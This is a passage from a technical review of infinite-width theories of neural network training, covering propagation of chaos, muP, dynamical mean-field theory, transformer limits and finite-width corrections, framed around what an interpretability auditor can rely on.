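$$\frac{d\Delta_i}{dt}= A_i(t)\,\Delta_i-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N B_{ij}(t)\,\Delta_j+\varepsilon_i .$$

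$A_i$ measures how neuron $i$'s velocity depends on its own position, and $B_{ij}$ measures how displacing neuron $j$ affects neuron $i$. The sampling error $\varepsilon_i$ is about $1/\sqrt N$, plus about $1/\sqrt n$ if the finite network trains on $n$ examples while the infinite one trains on unlimited data.

The gaps stay small in a simple case. Suppose there is one input with target 1, each neuron is a single number, and the output is the average of those numbers. If the infinite population starts with mean 0, training moves every neuron up by exactly 1. A network of 100 neurons with standard deviation 1 might start with a mean of 0.1, so its neurons move up by 0.9. The limit then predicts the final output of 1 exactly, but each neuron in the network finishes 0.1 below its twin in the infinite population.

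Gaps can also grow, whenever $A_i$ amplifies them. The early proofs took the largest rate $C$ at which any gap could grow at any time and applied it to all gaps throughout training. The result is a bound of the form

$$|\Delta_i|\lesssim \frac{e^{Ct}}{\sqrt N}.$$

For a fixed training time, the bound guarantees an error that falls as $1/\sqrt N$. But to guarantee the same accuracy over longer training, the width $N$ has to grow exponentially with time. Glasgow and colleagues note that the bound is therefore useful only when the training time is constant or grows like the logarithm of the input dimension $d$. Adding noise to the training steps can remove the exponential from the error bound, but learning may then take exponential time.

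### Self-concordance and the polynomial-width theorem

Many targets take much longer than logarithmic time to learn. A single-index target depends on the input only through one direction $w_*$, so that $y=\sigma(w_*\cdot x)$ for some function $\sigma$. Suppose the neurons are unit vectors and a neuron's alignment with the target direction is $\alpha=|w\cdot w_*|$. When $\alpha$ is small,

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx\alpha^{k-1},$$

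up to a constant. Here $k$, the information exponent, is the lowest degree that appears when $\sigma$ is expanded in Hermite polynomials, the natural polynomials for Gaussian inputs. A random unit vector starts with $\alpha$ near $1/\sqrt d$, so a large $k$ makes for a very slow start.

For $k=4$ and $d=100$, a typical neuron starts at $\alpha=0.1$ and would reach $\alpha=1$ at time 49.5 if the equation held all the way. Over that time, a small initial error would grow by a factor of $(\alpha_t/\alpha_0)^3=1{,}000$. The early style of bound gives a much larger factor. The velocity $\alpha^3$ has slope $3\alpha^2$, which reaches 3 at the end, and applying that rate from the beginning gives $e^{3\times49.5}$, or about $3\times10^{64}$.

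The condition behind the better estimate is a form of self-concordance, which bounds a neuron's sensitivity to its own position by a multiple of its velocity. In the single-index case it reads

$$\lVert A_i\rVert\;\lesssim\;\frac{k-1}{\alpha_i}\,\frac{d\alpha_i}{dt}.$$

The right-hand side is $k-1$ times the rate of change of $\log\alpha_i$. Integrating it shows that an error introduced at time $s$ grows by at most a factor of about $(\alpha_t/\alpha_s)^{k-1}$, which is polynomial in $d$ for a typical neuron. A neuron that stays near its starting alignment for a long time hardly amplifies errors, because $\alpha_t/\alpha_s$ stays close to 1.

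This controls each neuron separately. Errors could still pass from neuron to neuron, and the polynomial growth each one adds could compound into exponential growth. Glasgow and colleagues rule this out with a second condition, that among neurons still far from the target direction, the average influence of an error is at most about 1/T, where T is the training time. Single-index targets meet this condition because the neurons point in scattered directions and leave their slow phase at different times. Near the target direction, training pulls back any neuron that strays.

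Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, incoming weights on the unit sphere, fixed outgoing weights and Gaussian inputs. The target's $\sigma$ has to be the network's own nonlinearity, an even polynomial with non-negative Hermite coefficients and $k\ge4$. Training takes a time of order $d^{(k-2)/2}$ for a fixed target accuracy $\delta^2$. If

$$N\ge d^{13k}\quad\text{and}\quad n\ge d^{11k},$$

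then, with high probability, the finite and infinite networks' outputs differ by at most $3\delta^2$ in mean square until the infinite network's own error has fallen to $\delta^2$. Glasgow and colleagues believe it is the first guarantee of this kind with polynomial width and training times longer than $\log d$. The number of examples also depends on the target's lowest Hermite degree, whereas a very wide lazy network needs a number that grows with the highest.

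The condition on width is polynomial but impractical, since it requires $10^{104}$ neurons when $d=100$ and $k=4$. The experiments are much more encouraging. Glasgow and colleagues trained narrow networks alongside wider ones containing the same initial neurons, and beyond a certain width the squared difference in outputs fell at least as fast as $1/N$. They included targets that violate their assumptions, hoping to find a case where propagation of chaos fails, but found none.

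The analysis also shows that, in this setting, if the two outputs stay close throughout training, the neurons stay close to their twins on average. An auditor with the initial weights could then predict roughly where most neurons end up. A few neurons could still end far from their twins even if the average gap is small, and in the group's plots the gaps vary greatly from neuron to neuron.

Glasgow and colleagues also describe how the limit can fail if the weights can leave the sphere and the nonlinearity scales with its input, so that a neuron's contribution can grow without bound. In an infinite population, a tiny fraction of neurons start with an unusually good alignment, about $d^{-1/k}$, and training can enlarge these until they dominate the output. For $k=4$ and $d=10{,}000$, ignoring constants, this fraction is $e^{-100}$. The infinite network learns the target in a time of order 100,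 while a network of any realistic width has no such neurons and needs a time of order 10,000. For most of that time, the finite network has learned almost nothing, although the infinite network has already learned the target.

### Deep networks and muP

Applying the $1/N$ prefactor at every layer of a deep network does not work. At initialization it leaves a signal of size $1/\sqrt N$, and each further layer shrinks it again. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) names these vanishing signals and gradients as the reason that standard mean-field scalings degenerate in deep architectures. In muP, the prefactor between hidden layers stays at $1/\sqrt N$, and only the output uses $1/N$:

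$$h^{\ell+1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}W^\ell\phi(h^\ell),\qquad f=\frac{1}{\gamma N}\,w\cdot\phi(h^{\text{last}}).$$

*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) uses this form with a learning rate proportional to $N\gamma^2$. The constant $\gamma$ controls how much the features change, and training becomes lazy as $\gamma$ goes to zero.

It may seem odd that a hidden layer with the prefactor $1/\sqrt N$ can learn features. Consider one gradient step on one example with error $e$. It changes the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ by an amount proportional to

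$$\frac{\gamma\, e}{\sqrt N}\,g_i\,\phi(h_j),$$

where $g_i$ is the error signal that reaches neuron $i$, rescaled so that its size does not depend on $N$. The next time the network sees this example, these changes alter the input to neuron $i$ by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_j\frac{\gamma\,e}{\sqrt N}\,g_i\,\phi(h_j)^2=\gamma\,e\,g_i\cdot\frac1N\sum_j\phi(h_j)^2 .$$

The last factor is an average, so the change does not shrink with width. The individual weights started at about size 1 and changed by about $1/\sqrt N$, or 1 percent in a layer of 10,000 neurons. Comparing those weights one by one before and after training would show very little difference, even if the layer's representation had changed completely.

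### Dynamical mean-field theory

To calculate what such a network learns, theorists use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered magnets. It replaces the weights with a few shared quantities, namely kernels and error signals, and describes one typical neuron that responds to them. For a network with one hidden layer, let $e_\mu(s)$ be the target minus the output on training example $\mu$ at time $s$, assuming squared error. A neuron with hidden value $h$ and outgoing weight $z$ then follows

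$$h(x,t)=\chi(x)+\gamma\int_0^t\sum_\mu e_\mu(s)\,\phi'\big(h(x_\mu,s)\big)\,z(s)\,\frac{x\cdot x_\mu}{d}\,ds,$$

$$z(t)=\psi+\gamma\int_0^t\sum_\mu e_\mu(s)\,\phi\big(h(x_\mu,s)\big)\,ds,$$

and the network's output is the population average

$$f(x,t)=\frac1\gamma\,\big\langle z(t)\,\phi(h(x,t))\big\rangle .$$

The random numbers $\chi$ and $\psi$ come from the neuron's initial weights. To solve the equations, a computer draws many pairs $(\chi,\psi)$, averages over them to get the output, calculates the errors, advances every simulated neuron by a small step, and repeats. For deeper networks, the computer must keep track of more, because the same random matrix carries signals forward and errors backward, which makes a neuron's next step depend on its whole history.

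In these equations all neurons share the errors and differ only in $\chi$ and $\psi$. Given the history of the errors, they are independent, much as neurons in Vaintrob's picture are independent given their jobs. For example, to compute the two-bit parity $|x_1+x_2|-1$, half of the neurons could respond to $x_1+x_2$ when it is positive, and the other half to $-(x_1+x_2)$ when that is positive. Neither half computes the parity alone. Each neuron took its role because of its own starting weights and the shared errors, so knowing one neuron's role doesn't help predict another's. If each role has probability one half, a layer of 100 neurons will have about 50 in each, give or take 5.

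The theory also predicts how labels shape a representation. For a linear network with one hidden layer, trained from a random start on plentiful data with no preferred direction, Lauditi and colleagues quote the final feature kernel as

$$K(x,x')=x\cdot x'+c\;y(x)\,y(x'),\qquad c=\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}-1 .$$

Training makes the layer's representations of two inputs more similar when their targets agree. At $\gamma=3$, squared distances along the target's direction grow by a factor of about 3.2. In the fixed-kernel limit, $c=0$ for any labels. An auditor could measure $c$ directly from the hidden activities.

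Simon and colleagues say it is now widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features, but the mathematical support varies. Yang and Hu, who introduced muP, proved limits for deep networks in 2021 using a technique called Tensor Programs, while much of the dynamical mean-field literature uses physicists' path-integral methods, which give equations that look exact but are not fully proved. A limit also gives no error estimate for a given width, so the $1/N$ corrections must be calculated separately. The order of limits matters here too. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) notes that the theory holds the input dimension, batch size and number of steps fixed while the width grows. In that regime it describes wide convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but it overestimates performance when there is a lot of data relative to the size of the model.

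### Transformers have several infinite limits

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. A head computes a list of numbers called a query at one position in the text, compares it with a list called a key at each other position, and copies information from the positions that match best. The width of the residual stream is the number of heads times the length of each key, so the model can grow wider through more heads or longer keys. It can also grow deeper through more layers. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) works out what happens in each case.

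| What goes to infinity | What happens to attention in the limit |
|---|---|
| Key dimension, with the number of heads fixed | All heads in a layer become identical |
| Number of heads, with the key dimension fixed | Heads stay different and become independent draws from one distribution |
| Depth, with each layer's contribution divided by depth | Attention weights learn, but the initial representation loses structure |
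| Depth, with each contribution divided by the square root of depth | The initial structure survives, but the weights inside each layer stay frozen |

The heads merge in the first case because each head's behaviour depends on averages over its key dimensions. Once these averages stop fluctuating, all heads start from the same values and receive the same updates. Bordelon and colleagues confirmed this in vision transformers trained for 2,500 steps. With the muP rule, which divides the product of key and query by the key dimension, the variance between heads fell as the inverse square of that dimension. With the more common rule, which divides by the square root of the key dimension, the heads stayed different. But they also showed that the common rule has no stable limit under plain gradient descent as the key dimension grows.

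An auditor may want to know what happens when one head of a 12-head model is switched off. The key-dimension limit makes all 12 heads interchangeable, so it cannot describe a model in which one head has a special role. The many-heads limit allows heads to have different roles but makes each one a small part of a large population. A model with 12 heads of dimension 64 is not obviously close to either limit.

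Depth complicates the choice further. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) describes each layer as a distribution over heads. If each layer's contribution is divided by the depth, the signal follows an ordinary differential equation from layer to layer. If it is divided by the square root of the depth, the signal follows a stochastic differential equation. When the key dimension also goes to infinity under the square-root rule, Bordelon and colleagues find that attention scores stay at zero throughout training, so every head averages over positions. For networks whose width and depth grow together, *Sliding Networks* (2026) derives limits for gradient descent, Muon and Adam that generally differ.

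*Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* reports experiments on small language models trained on web text for 10,000 steps with Adam. Bordelon and colleagues started with 4 layers and 8 heads of dimension 8, then enlarged one quantity at a time. Adding heads lowered the loss under both attention rules, while adding layers helped little. Enlarging the keys helped much more under the square-root rule, which lacks a stable limit under gradient descent, than under the other. They state that large networks do not generally operate close to their infinite limits. Their exact theory covers only gradient descent for a fixed number of steps, and they expect finite-size effects to become significant when training time grows with model size, as it does in practice.

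### Learnable at infinite width, learnable at polynomial width

Another kind of result compares what networks of different widths can learn, rather than following one network through training. Vaintrob and Hänni prove that, at mean-field scaling, a Bayesian learner with infinitely many neurons does not learn targets that no reasonably sized network could represent. If it did, its mechanisms would be of little interest to an auditor.

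They consider inputs of $d$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and targets between $-1$ and 1. The learner draws its weights from the same Bayesian distribution as before, with $\beta=N\bar\beta$, so that $\bar\beta$ sets how strongly the data count per neuron. For a family of targets, one for each $d$, and a network of fixed depth, they prove that the following are equivalent:

1. The infinitely wide learner reaches vanishing average error from a number of random examples that is polynomial in $d$.
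2. A learner of some polynomial width does the same.
3. Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with vanishing average error.

The proof measures the complexity of a target by how unlikely a random network is to fit it. A network of width $N$ drawn from the prior has error below $\varepsilon$ with probability about $e^{-Ns}$, where $s$ is what Vaintrob and Hänni call the reduced entropy. If $s$ is 5, each neuron contributes a factor of about $e^{-5}$ to this probability, however many neurons there are. Every target has a finite $s$, because a network of width about $2^d$ can memorize all the inputs. The three statements hold exactly when $s$ grows no faster than a polynomial in $d$.

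### Cloning a small network into a wide one

The first half of the proof starts from a small network and shows that $s$ is small. Suppose a layer has two neurons with outputs 1 and 0.5, and a neuron in the next layer reads them with weights 3 and 1. With the prefactor $1/\sqrt2$, it receives

$$\frac{3\times1+1\times0.5}{\sqrt2}\approx2.47.$$

Now replace each of the two neurons with 100 copies and divide the outgoing weights by $\sqrt{100}$, which makes them 0.3 and 0.1. The prefactor becomes $1/\sqrt{200}$, and the sum is unchanged:

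$$\frac{100\times0.3\times1+100\times0.1\times0.5}{\sqrt{200}}\approx2.47.$$

Doing this at every layer produces a wide network that computes the same function.

Such a network is not especially improbable under the prior. The copies in a group have almost the same output, so the 200 incoming weights need not all be exactly 0.3 or 0.1, as long as they sum to about 30 over one group and about 10 over the other. Under the prior, a sum of 100 independent weights has standard deviation 10, so these sums are three standard deviations and one standard deviation from zero, as unusual as the original weights 3 and 1. The other 198 combinations of weights can take any typical random values, since their effects nearly cancel. How improbable each neuron's weights are therefore depends on the two original neurons and not on the number of copies, and the reduced entropy stays small.

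### Subsampling a wide network down to a small one

The other half starts from an infinitely wide network with small reduced entropy and builds a small network with the same outputs. Keeping a random few thousand neurons would be enough if they were samples from a known, fixed distribution. But the distribution is learned, and it could depend weakly on the data along a very large number of directions.

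Vaintrob and Hänni use the feature kernel to separate the directions into two groups. Directions with eigenvalues above a chosen cutoff $\lambda_0$ are active, and the rest are lazy. Their nonlinearity never exceeds 1 in size, so the kernel's eigenvalues sum to at most 1, and no more than 100 of them can exceed 0.01 however wide the layer is. For the active directions, they sample a polynomial number of neurons and set the incoming weights to reproduce the learned values. For the lazy directions, they discard the learned values and draw new random ones from the prior.

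The lazy part has to be replaced because dropping it would change the result. Take a nonlinearity that clips its input to between 0 and 1, and a neuron whose active part is 0 and whose lazy part is equally likely to be $+0.5$ or $-0.5$. Its average output is 0.25, but without the lazy part the output would be 0. Fresh noise from the same distribution keeps the average at 0.25. The learned lazy values differ slightly from pure noise, and the proof bounds the effect of swapping them on a bounded, smooth function of the neuron's values at $p$ inputs by

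$$p\,\sqrt{\lambda_0}\;c,$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the loss acts on the lazy directions. A low enough cutoff makes this negligible.

The resulting network agrees with the infinite one to within any chosen $\delta$ on all $2^d$ inputs, with a width polynomial in $d$, $s$ and $1/\delta$. This is far stronger than matching average loss, because it covers rare inputs too. But the infinite network is accurate about the target only on average, so if it makes a serious mistake on one input in a million, the finite network will reproduce it.

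### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem bounds the number of examples the Bayesian learner needs, but it does not bound the time needed to sample from the Bayesian distribution. Since small networks can compute parities, the theorem implies that the Bayesian learner can learn every parity from polynomially many examples. Shoshani and Shamir showed that networks trained by noisy gradient descent fail on all but the smallest parities.

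The other conditions also exclude much of current practice. The nonlinearity has to be bounded, which helps to prevent specialization, in which a few neurons carry a feature alone. This rules out the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The inputs have to be strings of bits, which fits logic problems better than photographs. The exponents in the polynomials grow in proportion to depth. If each layer contributed a factor of $d^2$, for instance, then with $d=100$ a bound of $10^{12}$ neurons at three layers would become $10^{48}$ at twelve. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that their constants are practical, and they leave widths between polynomial and infinite to a companion paper.

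The infinite network may not be unique either, because its equations can have several self-consistent solutions, which Vaintrob and Hänni call vacua. The learner's distribution can be a mixture of these solutions, in which case kernels stop fluctuating only within a single solution. An auditor would have to determine which solution the network is near before using the limit to describe its representations.

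Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that some small network computes the same function as the infinite one. The network under audit may compute that function in a different way. For example, two-bit parity can be written as $|x_1+x_2|-1$ or $1-|x_1-x_2|$, which match on all four inputs. A network built on the first formula has neurons that respond when the bits agree, while one built on the second has neurons that respond when they differ. Switching off the neurons for positive $x_1+x_2$ in the first network flips its answer on $(1,1)$, while switching off those for positive $x_1-x_2$ in the second flips its answer on $(1,-1)$.

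## Computing the corrections for finite width

Physicists often study a large but finite system by solving the infinite one and then calculating how much the finite one differs. Theorists have done this for both kinds of infinite-width limit. These corrections can make an explanation more accurate and can also show when a network is too far from the limit for the explanation to hold.

### What the series expands

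Choose a property $O$ of the trained network, such as its output on one input or one entry of a kernel. Hold the dataset, depth and training time fixed, and average $O$ over random seeds. The expansion in $1/N$ is

$$\langle O\rangle_N = O_\infty + \frac{O_1}{N} + \frac{O_2}{N^2} + \dots$$

$O_\infty$ is the value in the limit, and $O_1/N$ is the leading finite-width bias. Individual networks vary around the average over seeds with a variance of about $1/N$, so a typical network is about $1/\sqrt N$ from that average. If all the constants were 1, a network of width 10,000 would differ from its limit by about 1 percent, and the average over seeds would differ by 0.01 percent.

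Bias can affect the loss as much as variance does. If the infinite network has an error $e_\infty$ and the average error at width $N$ is $e_\infty + e_1/N$, squaring the average error adds a term $2e_\infty e_1/N$ to the loss, which is the same order as the variance.

The series is useful while each term is much smaller than the one before. Whether that is so depends on the coefficients as well as on $N$, as a network simple enough to solve exactly shows. Let $f = N^{-1/2}\sum_i a_i w_i$, with one training input equal to 1 and a target $y$. Its tangent kernel is $\Theta = \frac1N\sum_i(a_i^2+w_i^2)$, and gradient descent in small steps gives

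$$\frac{df}{dt} = \Theta\,(y-f), \qquad \frac{d\Theta}{dt} = \frac4N\, f\,(y-f).$$

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives $\Theta^2 = \Theta_0^2 + 4(f^2-f_0^2)/N$. If the output starts at 0 and the kernel at 2, training multiplies the kernel by

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{y^2}{N}} = 1 + \frac{y^2}{2N} - \frac{y^4}{8N^2} + \dots$$

With 100 neurons and a target of 1, the kernel grows by 0.5 percent, and the first correction is almost exact. With a target of 20, the kernel grows by a factor of 2.24, but the series gives successive estimates of 1, 3, 1, 5 and −5 as terms are added. The terms keep growing, so one can tell that the series has failed without knowing the exact answer. Experiments can also show when one correction is not enough, because measurements at several widths, plotted against $1/N$, then lie on a curve instead of a straight line.

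Adding more terms would not help here, because the series starts from the wrong limit. With the prefactor $1/(\gamma N)$, the same 100 neurons and a target of 20 correspond to $\gamma=2$ and a target of 1. If $\gamma$ stays fixed as the width grows, the network approaches the feature-learning limit, which gives the right kernel growth, a factor of $\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}=2.24$, without any corrections.

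### Depth divided by width

Corrections around the fixed kernel begin with the randomness of the kernel before training. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied fully connected ReLU networks with $L$ layers of weights and width $N$. They proved that

$$\frac{\mathbb E[\Theta(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb E[\Theta(x,x)]^2} \simeq e^{5L/N},$$

where $\simeq$ means up to constant factors that do not depend on the network. The kernel therefore becomes deterministic when width grows at fixed depth, but not when width and depth grow together.

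The exponential arises because noise multiplies from layer to layer. With standard initialization, a ReLU layer multiplies the squared length of its input by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/N$. The product of $L$ such factors has a second moment of $(1+5/N)^L$, or about $e^{5L/N}$. For two networks of width 256, setting the unknown constants to 1 gives:

| | Depth 4 | Depth 32 |
|---|---|---|
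| Depth divided by width | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| $e^{5L/N}$ | 1.08 | 1.87 |
| First-order estimate, $1+5L/N$ | 1.08 | 1.63 |
| Standard deviation of the kernel, relative to its mean | 29% | 93% |

The layers are equally wide in both networks, but in the deeper one the kernel's size depends mostly on the random seed. When layers differ in width, the sum of $1/N$ over the layers replaces $L/N$. One layer of 16 neurons adds $1/16$ to this sum, as much as 16 layers of 256, so an auditor should look for narrow layers before relying on an average width.

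Depth also makes the kernel change more. For a first gradient step on one example with input dimension $d$, Hanin and Nica found that the average relative change in $\Theta(x,x)$ scales as the learning rate times $\frac{L^2}{Nd}e^{5L/N}$. By this formula, the relative change is about 110 times as large in the 32-layer network as in the 4-layer one. Hanin and Nica conjecture that networks with a small but nonzero $L/N$ can learn features weakly while remaining stable enough to train.

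Their results describe networks at initialization and at the first training step. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), Roberts, Yaida and Hanin extend the calculation to the predictions of trained networks. They find that the ratios that set the size of the corrections also scale as $L/N$, apart from one subdominant contribution.

Averaging over seeds can hide these effects completely. Hanin and Nica's formula for the mean of $\Theta(x,x)$ does not depend on width. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, prove that the means of these diagonal entries need no finite-width correction for ReLU and other scale-invariant nonlinearities. Averaging $\Theta(x,x)$ over many 32-layer networks would therefore show no sign of finite width, even though individual kernels might differ from that average by more than half its value.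 For entries that do need correction, Guillen and colleagues found that first-order formulas matched randomly sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above.

### A hierarchy of kernels

To follow the kernel during training, theorists need an equation for its rate of change. Call the output $O_1$ and the tangent kernel $O_2$. Let $O_{s+1}(x_1,\dots,x_s,x_j)$ measure how much a step that corrects the output on $x_j$ changes $O_s(x_1,\dots,x_s)$. Then

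$$\frac{dO_s(x_1,\dots,x_s)}{dt} = -\sum_j O_{s+1}(x_1,\dots,x_s,x_j)\,\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big).$$

These equations are exact at any width, but each one depends on the next, so the list never ends. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, truncate the list by counting powers of $N$, which they do by drawing each average as a graph, a method from particle physics. They conclude that $O_5$ and everything above it affect the result only at order $1/N^2$. In the one-input network, for example, $O_3=4f/N$, $O_4=4\Theta/N$ and $O_5=16f/N^2$.

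To get the $1/N$ correction, one can therefore freeze $O_4$ at its initial value and work back up the list. If $r_j(t)$ is the error on example $j$ under the fixed kernel, the kernel's change is

$$\Theta_1(x,x';t) = -\int_0^t\! dt'\sum_j O_3(x,x',x_j)\,r_j(t') + \int_0^t\! dt'\!\int_0^{t'}\! dt''\sum_{j,k} O_4(x,x',x_j,x_k)\,r_k(t'')\,r_j(t').$$

Putting this kernel back into the equation for $f$ gives the corrected output. $O_3$ and $O_4$ come from the initial weights of the network in question, so the formula predicts how that network will train, not just the average over seeds. Dyer and Gur-Ari compared its predictions with individual networks trained on 20 handwritten digits, and the corrected curves tracked both the output and the kernel. However, the computation grows quickly with the dataset because $O_4$ holds one number for every ordered group of four inputs, repeats included, which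 means 160,000 numbers for 20 images and a trillion for 1,000.

The rule for counting powers of $N$ is a conjecture, though Dyer and Gur-Ari proved it for deep linear networks, for ReLU networks when all the inputs are equal, and for smooth networks with one hidden layer. They also measured several averages at widths from 128 to 8,192, using 1,000 seeds at each width. The rule gives an exponent of −1 for the average that controls the kernel's initial movement, and they measured −0.98, −1.03 and −1.01 for linear, ReLU and tanh networks.

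Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, supplied a proof for deep networks with smooth nonlinearities, which excludes ReLU. Up to logarithmic factors, the kernel changes at a rate of at most $(1+t)/N$. If one freezes the hierarchy at an even level $p$, the kernel's error is at most about

$$\frac{(1+t)\,t^{\,p-1}}{N^{p/2}}.$$

Keeping two more levels multiplies this bound by $t^2/N$. At a width of 10,000, that tightens the bound a hundredfold at time 10 but not at all at time 100. The guarantee also holds only until a time of about $\sqrt{\lambda N/n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel. In Huang and Yau's units, training takes a time of about $n/\lambda$, so the guarantee covers all of training only if $N$ is at least about $(n/\lambda)^3$. With 1,000 examples and $\lambda=1$, the width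 must be at least about a billion.

Even an accurate first-order correction can miss the effect of feature learning on test error, which is what an auditor most wants to know. *Lecture notes* (2026) cites a result showing that, in deep linear networks that learn from a teacher network, this effect appears only at second order or higher.

### Noise around the feature-learning limit

*Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) instead expands around the feature-learning limit. That limit already includes the large movement of the kernel, so the corrections need to account only for finite width.

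They collect the order parameters, such as the outputs and kernels at every training time, into one long list $q$. Across random seeds, its probability density is

$$p(q) \propto e^{N S(q)}.$$

The function $S$ has its maximum at $q_\infty$, the infinite-width solution, and multiplying it by a larger $N$ makes the peak sharper. Near the peak, $S$ is approximately quadratic, so $q$ is approximately Gaussian with covariance

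$$\frac{\Sigma}{N}, \qquad \Sigma = -\big[\nabla^2 S(q_\infty)\big]^{-1}.$$

The cubic and higher terms of $S$ shift the average of $q$, which produces the bias. This Gaussian describes typical seeds, but theorists have to propagate higher cumulants through the layers to describe rare outputs.

To find $\Sigma$, Bordelon and Pehlevan first calculate how noisy each kernel would be if it were an average over $N$ independent neurons and every other order parameter kept its limiting value. They then calculate how a disturbance in one order parameter affects the others.

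In lazy training, disturbances pass in only one direction. With one example and a fixed kernel $K$, the error is $y\,e^{-Kt}$, and a small change $\delta K$ in the kernel alters it by $-t\,y\,e^{-Kt}\,\delta K$. The variance of the error is therefore

$$y^2\,t^2\,e^{-2Kt}\,\mathrm{Var}(K).$$

The variation in error between seeds starts at zero, peaks at $t=1/K$ and then disappears as every network fits the example. If the kernel varies by 10 percent between seeds, the error varies by at most 3.7 percent of the target.

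Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the general version of this formula on two-layer ReLU networks with 100 neurons and 10 random training points. Across 500 seeds, it predicted the variance of the error in each eigenmode and the total over the training points. Kernel noise mixes the modes, so each mode's error variance depends on the whole spectrum, not only on its own eigenvalue.

When features change, prediction noise also affects the kernel. In the one-input network with prefactor $1/(\gamma N)$, the kernel grows at the rate $4\gamma^2 f\,(y-f)$. If it happens to start too large, the network fits the target sooner, the error disappears sooner, and the kernel has less time to grow. With 100 neurons, the initial kernel is $2\pm0.2$, a spread of 10 percent. For $\gamma=2$ and a target of 1, the final kernel is

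$$\sqrt{K_0^2+16} \approx 4.47\pm0.09,$$

which is a spread of only 2 percent. In lazy training the spread would remain at 10 percent. Bordelon and Pehlevan write that earlier proposals for such an expansion missed the effect of prediction noise on the kernel, without which the equations do not close.

The same reduction appeared in 1,000 tanh networks of width 256, each trained on a single example. The variance of the training error rose and then fell to zero. The variance on a test input settled at a nonzero level, which was lower in networks trained with a larger $\gamma$. Richer training can thus bring a network's kernels and predictions closer to their infinite-width values. This reduction came entirely from the feedback over time. The sampling noise from the neurons increased with $\gamma$, so the individual neurons did not become more uniform. An auditor could therefore be more confident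 in a kernel-level explanation of such a network, but not in a claim about any one neuron.

Other experiments showed where the leading correction becomes large:

- **Number of examples.** In two-layer linear networks with $n$ uncorrelated inputs, the infinite network's error changes only along the direction of the targets. A finite network also makes random errors along the other $n-1$ directions. The bias stays at order $1/N$, but the variance grows to order $n/N$, and the leading correction fails when $n$ is comparable with $N$.
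- **Depth.** In a depth-4 linear network, variance in the feature kernels built up from layer to layer on the forward pass, while variance in the gradient kernels built up on the backward pass. A larger $\gamma$ widened the gap between layers and could raise the peak variance of the training error. Relative to their mean size, however, the kernels became less noisy.
- **Learning rate.** With steps so large that the kernel oscillated instead of settling, the variance in two-layer networks of width 500 still fell during training. Large steps therefore don't by themselves rule out an infinite-width description.

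### A training speed that averaging does not restore

The bias was easy to see on a more realistic task. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained six-layer convolutional networks of several widths on CIFAR-10, with eight seeds at each width. Narrow networks learned more slowly, even when their outputs were averaged over the seeds. The researchers attribute this to a change in the average tangent kernel, which sets the speed of learning.

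They fitted the training loss of each averaged group with a curve of the form $e^{-R_N t}$. The rate $R_N$ was linear in $1/N$ for wide networks but deviated from this relation at widths of about 100 and below. The linear relation held well when they trained on only 64 images, which supports the idea that more data make the higher-order terms matter sooner.

Rescaling time by $R_N$ made the averaged training losses at different widths coincide. An auditor could then keep the infinite-width account of the average training loss and correct only its time scale. The rescaling also removes the misleading comparison at equal training times, when wider networks varied more between seeds because they had learned more. They varied less when compared at equal training accuracy.

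In another experiment on networks of width 64, varying $\gamma$ over the range tested barely affected accuracy but clearly changed how well the last layer's kernel matched the labels.

Calculating the correction from first principles is infeasible for such networks because the full covariance requires a matrix with about $T^4n^4$ entries for $T$ training steps and $n$ examples, or $10^{16}$ when both are 100. Neither the derivation nor the limit it starts from is fully proved.

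### When data grow with width

Most of the corrections so far assume that the width is much larger than the number of training examples, which is how *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) describes the usual perturbative expansions. In the proportional regime, both numbers go to infinity while their ratio $\alpha=n/N$ stays fixed, and the corrections do not disappear.

In *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Li and Sompolinsky (2020) solved this regime for linear networks under the Bayesian distribution over weights, in the limit where the network fits its training data exactly. They integrated out the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. Integrating out each layer produces a single number that rescales the kernel of the layer below, a process called kernel renormalization.

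The calculation is short for one hidden layer. Let $q$ be the factor that multiplies the infinite-width kernel, whose value in the limit is 1. A random network of width $N$ produces the factor $q$ with a probability of about

$$e^{-\frac N2(q-1-\ln q)}.$$

The $n$ training examples favour some values of $q$ over others through a second factor,

$$e^{-\frac n2\left(\ln q + r/q\right)}, \qquad r = \frac1n\, y^\top K^{-1} y.$$

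Here $r$ is 1 when the labels are about as large and as smooth as those a random infinite network would produce, and larger when they are harder to fit. Maximizing the product gives

$$q^2-(1-\alpha)q-\alpha r = 0.$$

Both exponents grow in proportion when the width and the dataset grow together, so the best value of $q$ depends only on $\alpha$ and $r$. With labels for which $r=4$:

| Examples per neuron, $\alpha$ | Exact factor $q$ | First-order estimate, $1+\alpha(r-1)$ |
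|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 |

The factor is 2 for a network with 1,000 neurons and 1,000 examples, and also for one with a million of each. The Gaussian approximation fails here too. At width 200, the probability of $q=2$ before training is about $e^{-31}$ using the exact exponent, but $e^{-50}$ using a Gaussian with the same variance. Fitting the data moves the network far into the tail of its initial distribution, where an expansion around typical values is inaccurate.

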